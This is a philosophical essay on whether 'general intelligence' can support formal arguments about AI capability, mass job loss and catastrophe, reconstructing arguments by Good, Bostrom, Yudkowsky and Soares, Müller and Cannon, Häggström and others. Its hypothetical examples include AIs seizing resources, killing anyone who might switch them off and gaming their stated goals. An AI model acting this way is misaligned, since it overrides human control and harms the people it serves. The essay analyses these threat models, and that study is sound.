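# Whether the concept of general intelligence can support formal arguments about AI capability and catastrophic risk

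## The arguments, and what a deduction needs from its terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match people across most cognitive tasks or, on some definitions, across most paid work. A superintelligence would greatly exceed people in virtually all cognitive domains. Since the 1950s, writers on AI have used ideas like these to argue that machines able to design better machines will set off runaway growth in capability, that a superintelligence will wipe out humanity, or that AGI will leave most people without paid work. Some of these writers present their conclusions as close to certain. Critics reply that nobody has defined "intelligence" exactly enough to prove such claims. Defenders answer that mathematical definitions exist, that no definition is necessary, or that nobody meant the case as a proof, and these answers are not always consistent with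 each other. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about logic, and the logic is easier to explain.

### Validity, soundness and equivocation

The author of a deductive argument offers premises which, if true, guarantee the conclusion. The argument is valid if the conclusion does follow from the premises, and sound if the premises are also true. Take two people who apply for the same office job:

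1. Anna is stronger than Ben.
2. The stronger applicant will get the job.
3. So Anna will get the job.

If "stronger" means "able to lift more" in both premises, the argument is valid but unsound, because offices do not hire by weightlifting. If it means "better qualified" in both, the argument is still valid and the premise about hiring is believable, but somebody who knows Anna only from the gym has no grounds for the premise about Anna. The argument is appealing because people mix the two meanings, using the gym sense in the premise about Anna and the hiring sense in the premise about hiring. Both premises are then true, but the conclusion does not follow. This mistake is called equivocation, which is using one word in two senses within an argument so that the conclusion only seems to follow.

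Anna's supporters can repair the argument by adding the premise that whoever lifts more is better qualified. That might be true at a firm that moves pianos, but it is a claim about the world that needs evidence, and the ambiguous word had hidden it. So a charge of equivocation seldom refutes an argument outright and more often reveals a missing premise.

A deduction about "more intelligent" systems works only if "intelligent" keeps the same meaning throughout. It also requires an ordering, meaning a fact about which of the systems being compared is more intelligent. There may be no such fact. If one athlete runs faster and another throws farther, neither is the better athlete overall until someone decides how to score the two events. Mathematicians call an ordering total if it ranks every pair and partial if it leaves some pairs unranked.

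Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, complained that two leading writers on superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, seem to assume that intelligence has one dimension and that the set of intelligent agents is well-ordered in the mathematical sense, though neither discusses intelligence at length in his books. (Strictly, a well-ordering is more than they need, since it requires every non-empty group of agents to have a lowest member. A total order would do. For some purposes a partial one would do too: a machine that beats every person at every task ranks above them all, however anyone weights the tasks.)

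The deduction also needs a premise that links intelligence to its effects. Without one, no conclusion about factories, armies or wages follows from an intelligence score, however exact.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument from which most later versions descend. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". From there Good reasoned roughly as follows:

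1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good therefore concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make. Müller quotes his proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good was less sure that the machine would arrive than he was of its consequences. Nobody built one in the twentieth century, and he had thought it only "more probable than not" that somebody would.

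The early steps of Good's argument are reasonably sound. He compared machines with people activity by activity, so he needed no single scale of intelligence, and he explicitly included machine design among the activities. However, he compared the machine with any one person, and teams design real computers, so the argument needs a machine that designs better than a team. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it designs machines better than they do, then it can produce a successor better than itself.

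The difficulty lies in the word "better". The successor can repeat the feat only if it is better at designing machines, rather than at medicine or chess. Even if every machine can build a better designer than itself, so that the chain never stops, an explosion does not follow. Design ability could run 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, with each gain half the size of the last. Every machine would then improve on its parent, but none would reach 2. To get an explosion, Good needed further premises about how large the gains are and how quickly they come. He could not derive either from his definition, so "unquestionably" was too strong. Whether the missing premises are true is an empirical question.

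### The argument for catastrophe

Most writers on AI risk start from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he described a system that "exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2018, starts its reconstruction of his case from this phrase. Good's machine is by definition superb at designing machines, but the word "virtually" means that a system could in principle meet Bostrom's definition while being mediocre at designing them. Anyone who wants to apply Good's argument to Bostrom's system therefore has to add the premise that it is not mediocre at designing machines.

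Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have published the best-known recent argument from superintelligence to disaster. Even opponents treat it as the text to answer: Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, consider the arguments vague and theoretical but say that the book comes closer than anything else to a canonical case. Its online companion page *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* gives an outline of the central chapters. With the premise that somebody builds the thing, the argument runs:

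1. Somebody will build a superintelligence.
2. It will pursue goals.
3. Those goals will differ from what people want.
4. Pursuing them will take resources that people need in order to live.
5. The superintelligence will be able to prevail over people.
6. So catastrophe will follow.

According to an article in Lawfare, the book's reasons for the premise that somebody will build it include that companies could automate AI research itself and that no law of physics requires silicon minds to remain inferior to biological ones. The book's main claim does not depend on this premise because it is a conditional, "if anyone builds it", and the authors hope that nobody will.

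The argument does not depend on malice. The Singularity Institute, as MIRI was formerly called, had already dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction and located the danger in competition for scarce resources. But the argument has a small gap. The outline is meant to show that a superintelligence's ends "would be better accomplished" if it took the resources people live on. To conclude that it will take them, we must also assume that it acts on the best means it can find and that nothing among its goals weighs heavily enough against doing so.

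Much of the support for the premises about goals and resources comes from two theses that Bostrom (2012) named and defended in *The Superintelligent Will*. One is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence, high or low, puts almost no limit in principle on what its final goals could be. By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end, including counting grains of sand. He allowed for exceptions, since a very simple system may have no room for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also noted that the thesis concerns what is logically possible. It can't be used to predict which goals engineers will in fact produce. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone doesn't guarantee that a machine will share human values, but the premise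 that its goals *will* differ still needs an argument.

The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals. Bostrom discussed five: survival, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology, and more resources. In his standard example, a machine that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi has reason to acquire unlimited computing hardware and to remove anyone who might switch it off. Bostrom claimed only that "many" agents are "likely" to pursue such goals. He added that an agent that can't easily expand, or that faces rivals of similar power, may lose more than it gains by seeking more resources. The thesis can therefore support the conclusion that a superintelligence would probably seek resources, but further premises are needed to conclude that it certainly would.

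The premises have to use "superintelligence" in the same sense throughout, and *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that Bostrom's do not. It identifies three notions of intelligence in his book: the ability to perform most or all human cognitive tasks, a single measurable quantity of general effectiveness, and skill at means-ends reasoning. These conflict most in his claims about power and goals. Bostrom needs the first notion to argue that a superintelligence could research, hack and manipulate its way to control, but he uses the third to argue that it might care only about paperclips. According to the essay, a machine good at all human cognitive tasks would be extraordinarily unlikely to keep caring only about paperclips, because those tasks include reflecting on one's own goals and pondering moral dilemmas.

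Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a similar objection from Müller and Michael Cannon, who accept orthogonality for instrumental reasoning but deny it for the richer kind of intelligence they think a machine would need to threaten humanity. Bales and colleagues reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any self-examination that transformed them.

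That seems a good answer, but only to part of the criticism. Being able to reason well about ethics is different from being moved by the result, and the objection works only if the ability leads to the motivation. But the critics are right that the orthogonality thesis for planning skill and the orthogonality thesis for the whole range of human abilities are different claims, just as Anna's two kinds of strength are different, so anyone defending the broader thesis has to argue for it separately.

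### The argument for mass job loss

The economic argument is shorter:

1. AGI will be able to do the work that most people do for pay.
2. Employers will use AGI wherever it does the work more cheaply.
3. So most people will lose their paid work.

An early relative appears in Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, where he predicted that after the "explosion" machines would take over all the problems of science and technology and people would no longer need to work. (No longer needing a job is a happier condition than being unable to find one. Good left open whether the result would be utopia or extermination.)

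This argument risks equivocating on "AGI". If the term means a system that matches people across most paid work, the opening premise is true by definition, and the open question is whether anyone has built such a system. If it means a system that matches people across most cognitive tasks, the premise is a substantive claim, since much paid work is partly physical. A company might announce AGI in the cognitive sense, and a commentator might then draw conclusions that hold only for the paid-work sense. The argument's conclusion also depends on AGI being cheaper than people in most jobs and on displaced people finding nothing else to do. Economists dispute the second assumption by citing comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive party can still gain from trade by doing the work that requires it to give up the least other output.

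### Near-certain and probable catastrophe

The damage a loose term does depends on how strong a conclusion the author wants. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) want a very strong one. They write that if any group builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die", and they deny that this is hyperbole. In a review of the book, Shariatmadari (2025) puts Yudkowsky's own estimate above 99%. He contrasts this with a 2024 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose median probability for outcomes as bad as human extinction was 5%, or 9% among those who had thought about the question a lot.

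Even if we grant that somebody builds the machine, four premises remain: it has goals, the goals differ from ours, pursuing them takes our resources, and the machine can prevail. If each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all four hold is about 66%. For that probability to reach 99%, the four must average about 99.7%. Other routes to catastrophe could add to the total, but they need arguments too. This leaves hardly any room for a premise that is merely plausible, or for a word whose meaning shifts slightly between premises.

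Yudkowsky and Soares present their claim as the "most direct extrapolation" from present knowledge, evidence and institutional conduct, not as a deduction. Their companion page compares intelligence to a forest fire, which burns people whether or not they understand combustion. They are right that observation can justify near-certainty without a definition. People are sure that fire burns because they have seen many fires. But nobody has yet seen a superintelligence, so most of the confidence has to come from reasoning about what such a system would be like. To justify 99% confidence, that reasoning has to be something like a proof.

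Bales and colleagues make a much weaker claim for the arguments, which they tell readers to take "as aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof". They build their own version around four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could be catastrophic, and why anyone would deploy them. They say explicitly that this version does not rely on a unified notion of general intelligence. It requires only that the systems be very good at tasks useful for gaining power, which they suggest calling "supercapability". They also describe two routes to power that require no superhuman mind. AI systems could become very numerous and cooperate, since software is easy to copy, or people might hand over control, as when a military lets AI run its drones.

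The philosopher Joe Carlsmith reportedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 above 10%, while David Thorstad doubts that the risk is even that large. These estimates don't depend on a valid argument from the meaning of a word. If a critic finds an equivocation in a purported proof, its conclusion is unsupported until someone supplies the missing premise. To challenge an estimate of 10%, the critic must also show how far it should fall.

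## The case that "intelligence" is too vague for deduction

Some critics of the arguments about superintelligence think that "intelligence" has no meaning clear enough to reason from. Others accept that the word has at least two clear meanings and try to find the exact step at which an argument equivocates between them.

### What a technical term has to do

Keith Adams argues in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026) that no concept in information theory, mathematics or computer science corresponds to "intelligence" in a way that would let anyone prove theorems about it, calculate limits on what it can achieve, or test whether a system has it. He says the abbreviations AGI and ASI (artificial superintelligence) sound more exact only because engineers are used to three-letter abbreviations that stand for exact things. His example of a real technical term is "hardness",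 which in complexity theory describes problems for which researchers believe no efficient general solution exists.

Adams suspects that the word "intelligence" resists definition. Once researchers can systematise and measure a mental process, people stop counting it as intelligence. Compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, once counted as AI, and so did heuristic search. But this pattern of usage doesn't stop anyone from stipulating a meaning, as physicists did with "work". Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published a mathematical definition of intelligence in 2007. Adams does not discuss it, but to maintain that no such concept exists, he would also have to claim that theirs is the wrong one.

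Adams's objection applies to every premise that contains the word "superintelligence", and most of all to the premise that a superintelligence will be able to prevail over people. That premise is about what the machine can do, and Adams argues that nobody can work out what a system can do just from being told that it is very intelligent. Bostrom's definition doesn't help much, because a machine could greatly exceed every human weather forecaster and still be unable to predict whether it will rain in six weeks.

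Adams also calls a probability of doom, or "p(doom)", a "type error, not a number". In programming, a type error is an attempt to use the wrong kind of value, such as dividing a name by three. The criticism seems half right. "The probability of extinction if somebody builds a superintelligence" depends on a vague condition, so two people who give different numbers may be imagining different machines. But "the probability that computer systems kill everybody before 2100" is a number about a reasonably clear event, which can be checked without measuring intelligence. Estimates of this probability are badly grounded because nobody has a good model for calculating it, but they aren't meaningless.

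Adams mainly wants a higher standard of argument. He thinks we should demand a formalism at least as stringent as complexity theory from anyone who proposes to nationalise the AI industry or ban whole branches of computing research, and he considers the worries too hard to falsify to justify such measures. This standard is fair for people who claim to have a proof, but it is far too strict as a general rule for policy, since governments restrict work on dangerous pathogens without a formal proof of pandemic risk.

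(Adams published the essay on the website of Pebblebed, an investment firm, and investors in technology may have money to lose if governments halt AI research. He makes a similar remark about the other side, where he thinks that money and prestige must have attracted some charlatans. Neither remark tells us whether "intelligence" is a technical term.)

The economist Robin Hanson had made a related point in 2011 with a parody called "The Betterness Explosion", on his blog Overcoming Bias. He put "betterness" where other people put "intelligence". Applied to the story of the intelligence explosion, the substitution gives something like this:

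1. Somebody discovers a general theory of how to make things better.
2. That person uses the theory to make many things better, including the theory.
3. The better theory makes everything better still, and so on.
4. So there will be a betterness explosion, and whoever owns the theory will leave everyone else far behind.

Few people would accept this argument, although its steps look much like the original ones. Its flaw is that better tea and better cars have no common ingredient that an inventor could increase. Hanson thought a comprehensive theory of intelligence would be much the same as a comprehensive theory of betterness. He allowed that such theories could exist but thought they were unlikely to add great power.

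One reader of the blog objected that Hanson's comparison of intelligence to betterness is a straw man. The reader argued that no single mechanism could underlie everything we call better, but that there may well be mechanisms behind all kinds of intelligent behaviour, and if so, engineers could improve them and raise performance generally. The reader's logic is right, because the parody refutes the original argument only if intelligence is like betterness in this respect, and Hanson can't establish that by swapping words. But the swap does show that the argument's form alone doesn't support its conclusion. Anyone who uses the argument has to give evidence that a common mechanism exists and that improving it also improves the ability to design machines.

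The parody mostly doesn't apply to Good's own version, because he explicitly included the design of machines among the things his machine does superbly. It works against looser versions, which assume that a machine that becomes "more intelligent" in some unspecified way will also become skilled at design.

### Whether there is such a thing as general intelligence

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology at the University of Edinburgh, goes further than Adams. She compares general intelligence with phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things released, and with the aether, the medium physicists once thought carried light. In an October 2025 post quoted in 4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, she wrote that "general intelligence" refers to nothing real and that a richer scientific frame can explain anything the concept once did. In the abstract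 of a Santa Fe Institute seminar, Vallor urges scientists to help delegitimize the concept in research and policy. She would ask which capabilities people and the planet need but lack, rather than when AGI will arrive.

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik holds a similar view. *Imitation and Intelligence*, King's E-Lab's account of a conference on the 75th anniversary of the Turing test, reports her as saying that there is no general intelligence, only a series of trade-offs, and that current AI excels at achieving a set goal.

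If Vallor is right, the premise that somebody will build a superintelligence is doubtful, because nobody can build a machine with a great deal of something that doesn't exist. But this would not show that AI is safe, just as giving up the concept of phlogiston did not show that wood is fireproof. Somebody who accepts everything Vallor says can restate the worry as a list of specific abilities, such as writing malicious software, persuading people and planning military campaigns better than any person can. The list requires separate evidence for each ability, or evidence that the abilities tend to occur together, whereas if there were a single general intelligence, evidence that a machine is brilliant at mathematics would also be evidence that it is good at persuasion.

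The blogger at 4gravitons agrees with Vallor about the science. Computing systems differ in memory, speed, algorithms and the data they learn from, and no rule of thumb works for every problem. But the blogger suggests that AGI could still make sense as a product, as a word processor does. Everybody knows what a word processor is, and it transformed office work, even though people still earn a living by writing and it didn't take over everything a 1960s secretary did. AGI could similarly be a package that covers enough intellectual tasks for employers to buy it rather than hire people.

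This makes the concept usable in the argument about jobs, which is about packages of that kind, but it helps the argument about catastrophe much less. The same blogger warns that you can't simply extrapolate the idea of general intelligence to any future machine, and adds that this limits what a superintelligence could look like.

Even people who are trying to build AGI disagree about what it is. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul et al., 2025) describes an "illusion of consensus" in which people assume they share a goal because they all use the same term. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the paper considers it contentious to put economic value first. It also argues that a vague goal leads to claims that no experiment could refute. It considers "intelligence" value-laden,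 like "health", because anyone who applies the term has to judge which abilities are desirable.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are criticising a research programme rather than a prediction of disaster, but their point weakens one reason for thinking that somebody will build the machine Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Several companies say they are working on AGI, but they may not be working on the same thing, or on that machine. The point about values is a weaker objection to the prediction, because "healthy" is value-laden too, and doctors can still predict that unhealthy patients will die sooner. Values do affect the ranking of systems with mixed strengths, since somebody has to decide how much each ability counts.

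### Two kinds of intelligence in one argument

General complaints about vagueness leave defenders an easy answer, which is to ask which step of the argument fails and why. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, try to tell them. They reduce the case for existential risk, here meaning a risk of human extinction, to two premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
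2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true if we read each one charitably. They object that the charitable readings use "intelligence" in different senses, not that the terms lack definitions. The premise about control is plausible for general intelligence, which is the human kind and more of it. The premise about goals (the orthogonality thesis) is plausible for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given end. With a different sense in each premise, the argument is invalid. If we use one sense throughout, the argument is valid, but they think one of the premises is then false.

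Müller and Cannon point out that even if general intelligence includes the instrumental kind, what holds for instrumental intelligence need not hold for general intelligence. A good swimmer may believe anything about the Roman Empire, but it doesn't follow that a good swimmer who is also a good historian may, because being a good historian can rule out some beliefs.

They try both repairs, first taking both premises to be about general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals, and someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to see this as a waste of a life. A machine that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that its goal could be anything at all.

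Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. An ordinary chess program has plenty of it but is not dangerous, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that winning depends on electricity, computing power and not being switched off, as in a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Müller and Cannon describe this as stepping outside the frame of the task. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can step back from the chessboard couldn't also step back from the goal of winning.

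Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who warn of disaster expect such a system to work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, and to conclude that it should kill everyone. But they do not seem to expect it to conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to expect the first conclusion but not the second.

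Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, denies that anyone needs to distinguish instrumental from general intelligence. A system can consider a claim without accepting it. Greater intelligence makes a system less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that claim is false. The claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal, is also false for an agent whose utility consists entirely of games won, since the killing has zero utility for it. A highly intelligent agent of this kind would therefore reject the claim.

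Häggström, a mathematician, also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. His example is a machine that wants only to make paperclips and wonders whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a criterion for comparing the two goals, and its only criterion is the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. An exception would be if a more powerful AI captured the machine, promised to maintain a heap of a hundred quadrillion paperclips if it changed its goal, and threatened to destroy it and every paperclip the AI found if it refused. The machine would then rewrite its own goal for the sake of paperclips. It would have gone well outside its original task, and even revised its final goal, using only means-ends reasoning. Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises.

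This seems to answer the charge that the argument must equivocate. A machine of the kind Häggström describes is coherent, and it could be dangerous. But his answer makes the argument depend on an unclear notion of "goal". The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why so intelligent a machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its goal. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". On this definition, nothing a machine does could count as giving up its final goal for a worthier one. So the definition doesn't settle whether engineers will ever build a machine with such a goal. Häggström leaves open whether people have any.

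Häggström also concedes that most of his defence fails if there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that discovers them will act on them. His appeal to stable goals would then be partly circular, he admits. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. Even if it is true, people might not be safe. If objective morality required as much pleasure as possible, a machine might have good moral reasons to replace us with something that produces pleasure more efficiently. Häggström doubts that the Tall Order is true but can't rule it out, so he lets it lower the probability of catastrophe, though not to zero. He estimates the existential risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%.

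*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) raises a biological objection to the orthogonality thesis. It argues that intelligence and values developed together in evolved creatures, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. On this view, the paperclip scenario is highly unrealistic because it assumes that the two are completely separate. But a tiger's intelligence is also tied to values in this sense, and tigers kill deer. To reassure us, the argument would have to show that the values that come with machine intelligence are friendly.

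How much this matters depends on how strong a conclusion the premises have to support. The argument that Müller and Cannon reconstruct concludes only that there is a *risk*. To block that conclusion, a generally intelligent machine would have to reliably reflect on its goals and improve them, not just be able to. Müller and Cannon's evidence is that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, but, as Bales and colleagues replied, many dangerous people never did. So a defender of the argument can give up the orthogonality thesis for general intelligence and use a more modest premise, that some generally intelligent machines might well keep a harmful goal. Müller and Cannon accept that purely instrumental AI could do very significant damage, and they think the risk is worth investigating because they might be wrong about the argument.

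The claim that catastrophe is nearly certain needs more than the modest premise, and an ambiguity in the orthogonality thesis may seem to provide it. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the thesis can be read in two ways. Bostrom's thesis is only about what is possible, and says that very few combinations of high intelligence and motive are ruled out. The stronger reading is that high intelligence is about equally likely to come with any set of motives. If that were true, a friendly machine would be very unlikely, and near-certainty would be much easier to defend.

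### Understanding people and doing what they want

Another objection is that the famous scenarios contradict themselves. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, takes one from a MIRI FAQ. Programmers tell a superintelligence to maximise human happiness, and it finds that rewiring people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars is easier than building a world they would enjoy. Loosemore replies that a machine intelligent enough to be unstoppable could not also believe that benevolence might mean forcing this on people. Bill Hibbard had made the same objection in 2006 to Yudkowsky's example of an AI that learns to recognise smiling faces and then tiles the galaxy with tiny smiley faces. Hibbard thought this machine would have to be clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a person.

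Yudkowsky answered that his critics were imagining a ghost in the machine that reads the program, notices the programmer's mistake and does the right thing instead. But the program itself produces the machine's behaviour. The machine may know what its makers wanted without being motivated to do it, just as a tax lawyer can know what the legislature intended and still use the loophole. Häggström gives the example of a Go-playing machine that says "Yes, but so what" in response to a true moral observation.

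This is a good answer to Hibbard, but Loosemore has another argument. Any intelligent machine would know that its concepts are imprecise, that it sometimes has to cut its reasoning short, and that its conclusions are sometimes wrong. When its programmers protest that the jars are a terrible idea, it should therefore suspect that it has made a mistake. The scenarios work, Loosemore says, only if the machine treats its conclusions as beyond question, and he calls this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects that a machine built on the doctrine would notice the contradiction and redesign itself. (He also accuses Legg and Hutter of redefining "intelligence" so that a machine like this could count as intelligent.)

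Whether Loosemore is right depends on what the machine is trying to do. If it is trying to make people happy in the ordinary sense, their protests are evidence that the jars won't work, and a competent reasoner would take notice. If it is trying to get the highest possible reading from a smile detector, the protests don't indicate a mistake, because tiny smileys do produce high readings. It could doubt its own reasoning and still find nothing to correct. MIRI's phrase about maximising human happiness could describe either goal, so Loosemore's criticism of that story is fair. He has shown that a superintelligence would not harm people through a simple misunderstanding. The premise that its goals will differ from ours has to rest on how engineers build and train it.

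### Learning and competence

"Intelligent" can describe what somebody is able to do or how quickly they learn. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objects that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate the two, because they refer to the competence of human adults, while "intelligence" often refers to the capacity to learn. A newborn baby learns languages very well but doesn't speak any yet, while a translation program may be competent in a hundred languages and learn nothing more after training. Competence and learning are hard to separate in people because everyone has to acquire skills for themselves, whereas engineers can copy a skill from one machine to another.

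Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find the same split in the meaning of "general". They list eight things that machine-learning researchers mean by the word. One entry contrasts a system that people could train for any task with a system that can already perform many predefined tasks. Other entries concern the variety of data a system can handle, or whether it can handle material that was not in its training data. A program that accepts text, pictures and sound is general in one of these senses even if it handles all three badly.

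In the argument about catastrophe, the distinction between learning and competence matters most to the premise that a superintelligence will be able to prevail, because winning a conflict takes competence at particular things. Someone who argues that a machine can do anything because it can learn anything leaves out the time, data and practice that learning requires. The reply is that a fast enough learner will soon be competent, so people gain only a delay. That may be true for skills a machine can easily practise inside a computer, such as playing Go. It is less obvious for skills that need experiments in the physical world. Drexler thinks the distinction is also crucial for controlling AI. A company could, for instance, keep the learning system in the laboratory and give customers only systems that have stopped learning.

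Drexler also uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against the idea that nearly all intelligent systems would seek resources and resist interference. If a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal, it can have limited goals that give it no reason to do either. He adds that some intelligent systems are not goal-seeking agents in the relevant sense.

### If AGI is already here

In February 2026 two philosophers, Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, and two colleagues, Mikhail Belkin and Leon Bergen, argued in a commentary in *Nature* that AGI already exists. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes the common informal definition they start from, on which a system is generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They admit that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but they think we can recognise clear cases without one, such as humans,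 who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not. They say that we judge other people by their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads, and that current language models qualify by the same standard.

Some philosophers who commented at Daily Nous were not persuaded. Daniel Story noted that the commentary defines AGI by comparison with humans and then dismisses the objection about bodily skills as an "anthropocentric bias". (According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a policy article in *Science* makes the broader complaint that a focus on human-like intelligence still influences the whole discussion of AGI and superintelligence.) Will Conner accused the commentary of equivocation because it points out that people would call a brain in a vat intelligent, when the question was whether it would be *generally* intelligent. Tim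 Maudlin objected that a large enough look-up table could in principle produce all the right answers, and nobody would call the table intelligent. This is a good objection to a theory of mind, but it matters less to an argument about danger, since a look-up table that shut down the power grid would do just as much harm as an intelligent system that did so.

If Chen and his co-authors are right, AGI already exists and humanity has survived its arrival. The arrival of AGI therefore doesn't entail catastrophe, at least not straight away, and anyone who argues from AGI to catastrophe needs another premise, which might be that AGI systems will build a superintelligence or come to pursue goals of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from superintelligence, so the commentary does not refute them. The argument that AGI will end most employment has a similar gap. Most people who had paid work before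 February 2026 did not lose it that month, so anyone who makes this argument must either mean something more by AGI than Chen and his co-authors do or expect a long delay.

The commentary also states that "intelligence does not require autonomy". It says that present language models do not form independent goals, and compares them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. If general intelligence is possible without independent goals, then the premise that a superintelligence will pursue goals does not follow from its being intelligent. A defender can insist that a system counts as AGI only if it has goals and acts on them. The premise about goals then becomes true by definition, but it becomes harder to show that anybody will build AGI, since a company's system could match people at almost every cognitive task and still not qualify.

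Critics can also use "general intelligence" inconsistently. Müller and Cannon expect a generally intelligent machine to be safer than a single-minded one because it can question its own goals. Chen and his co-authors count a system as generally intelligent even if it forms no goals of its own. A critic who is reassured because general intelligence already exists and would decide against killing us is using the term in two senses, which is the fallacy that Müller and Cannon complain about.

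## Mathematical definitions of intelligence

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the definition that Adams left out. It distills informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then replaces each part of that phrase with a mathematical object. This definition is precise enough to prove theorems about, but some of the most important theorems count against it.

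### From an agent to a score

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions based on what has happened so far. An environment is anything that responds with an observation and a reward, a number from 0 to 1. What goes on inside either one doesn't matter, so a person pressing keys counts as an agent.

Their example is a game in which somebody tosses two coins each round and the player wins a dollar for correctly guessing how many will land heads. The player is the agent, and the coins and payments are the environment. With fair coins, one head is the most likely result, so the player should always guess one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change the guess.

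The value V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. Legg and Hutter allow only environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. The coin game meets this condition if we give a reward of 1/2 for a right guess in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. With fair coins, an agent that always guesses one is right half the time, so its V is 1/2. An agent that always guesses zero is right a quarter of the time, so its V is 1/4.

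Legg and Hutter measure an agent's intelligence by adding up its values over every environment that a computer could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they can't all have the same weight, and Legg and Hutter give more weight to the simpler ones. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. In an IQ test, for example, the expected answer for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Giving simple environments more weight makes the measure reward agents that expect simple patterns, as Legg and Hutter intend.

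They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(μ), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. A row of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop. A row of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)). The universal intelligence of agent π is then

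Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all the computable environments μ.

The definition ranks some agents as one would hope. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. An agent that just records which actions have led to reward, and usually repeats them, scores higher because it can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually hard to prove which of two more sophisticated agents scores higher.

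### AIXI, and why nobody can compute it

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had already defined, achieves the highest possible score. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that could have produced its history. It weights each environment by its simplicity and by how well it predicted that history, works out the expected future reward of every possible course of action, and chooses the best.

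Nobody can build AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because both require K for infinitely many environments. To find K for even one environment, you would have to confirm that no shorter program describes it. You could try running all the shorter programs, but some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which.

AIXI is harder to compute than K. A program can produce a series of estimates of K that eventually settles on the right number, though nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no program can do even this for AIXI's actions, although a program can do it for an agent that falls slightly short of AIXI.

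I don't think this is a good reason to reject the definition.

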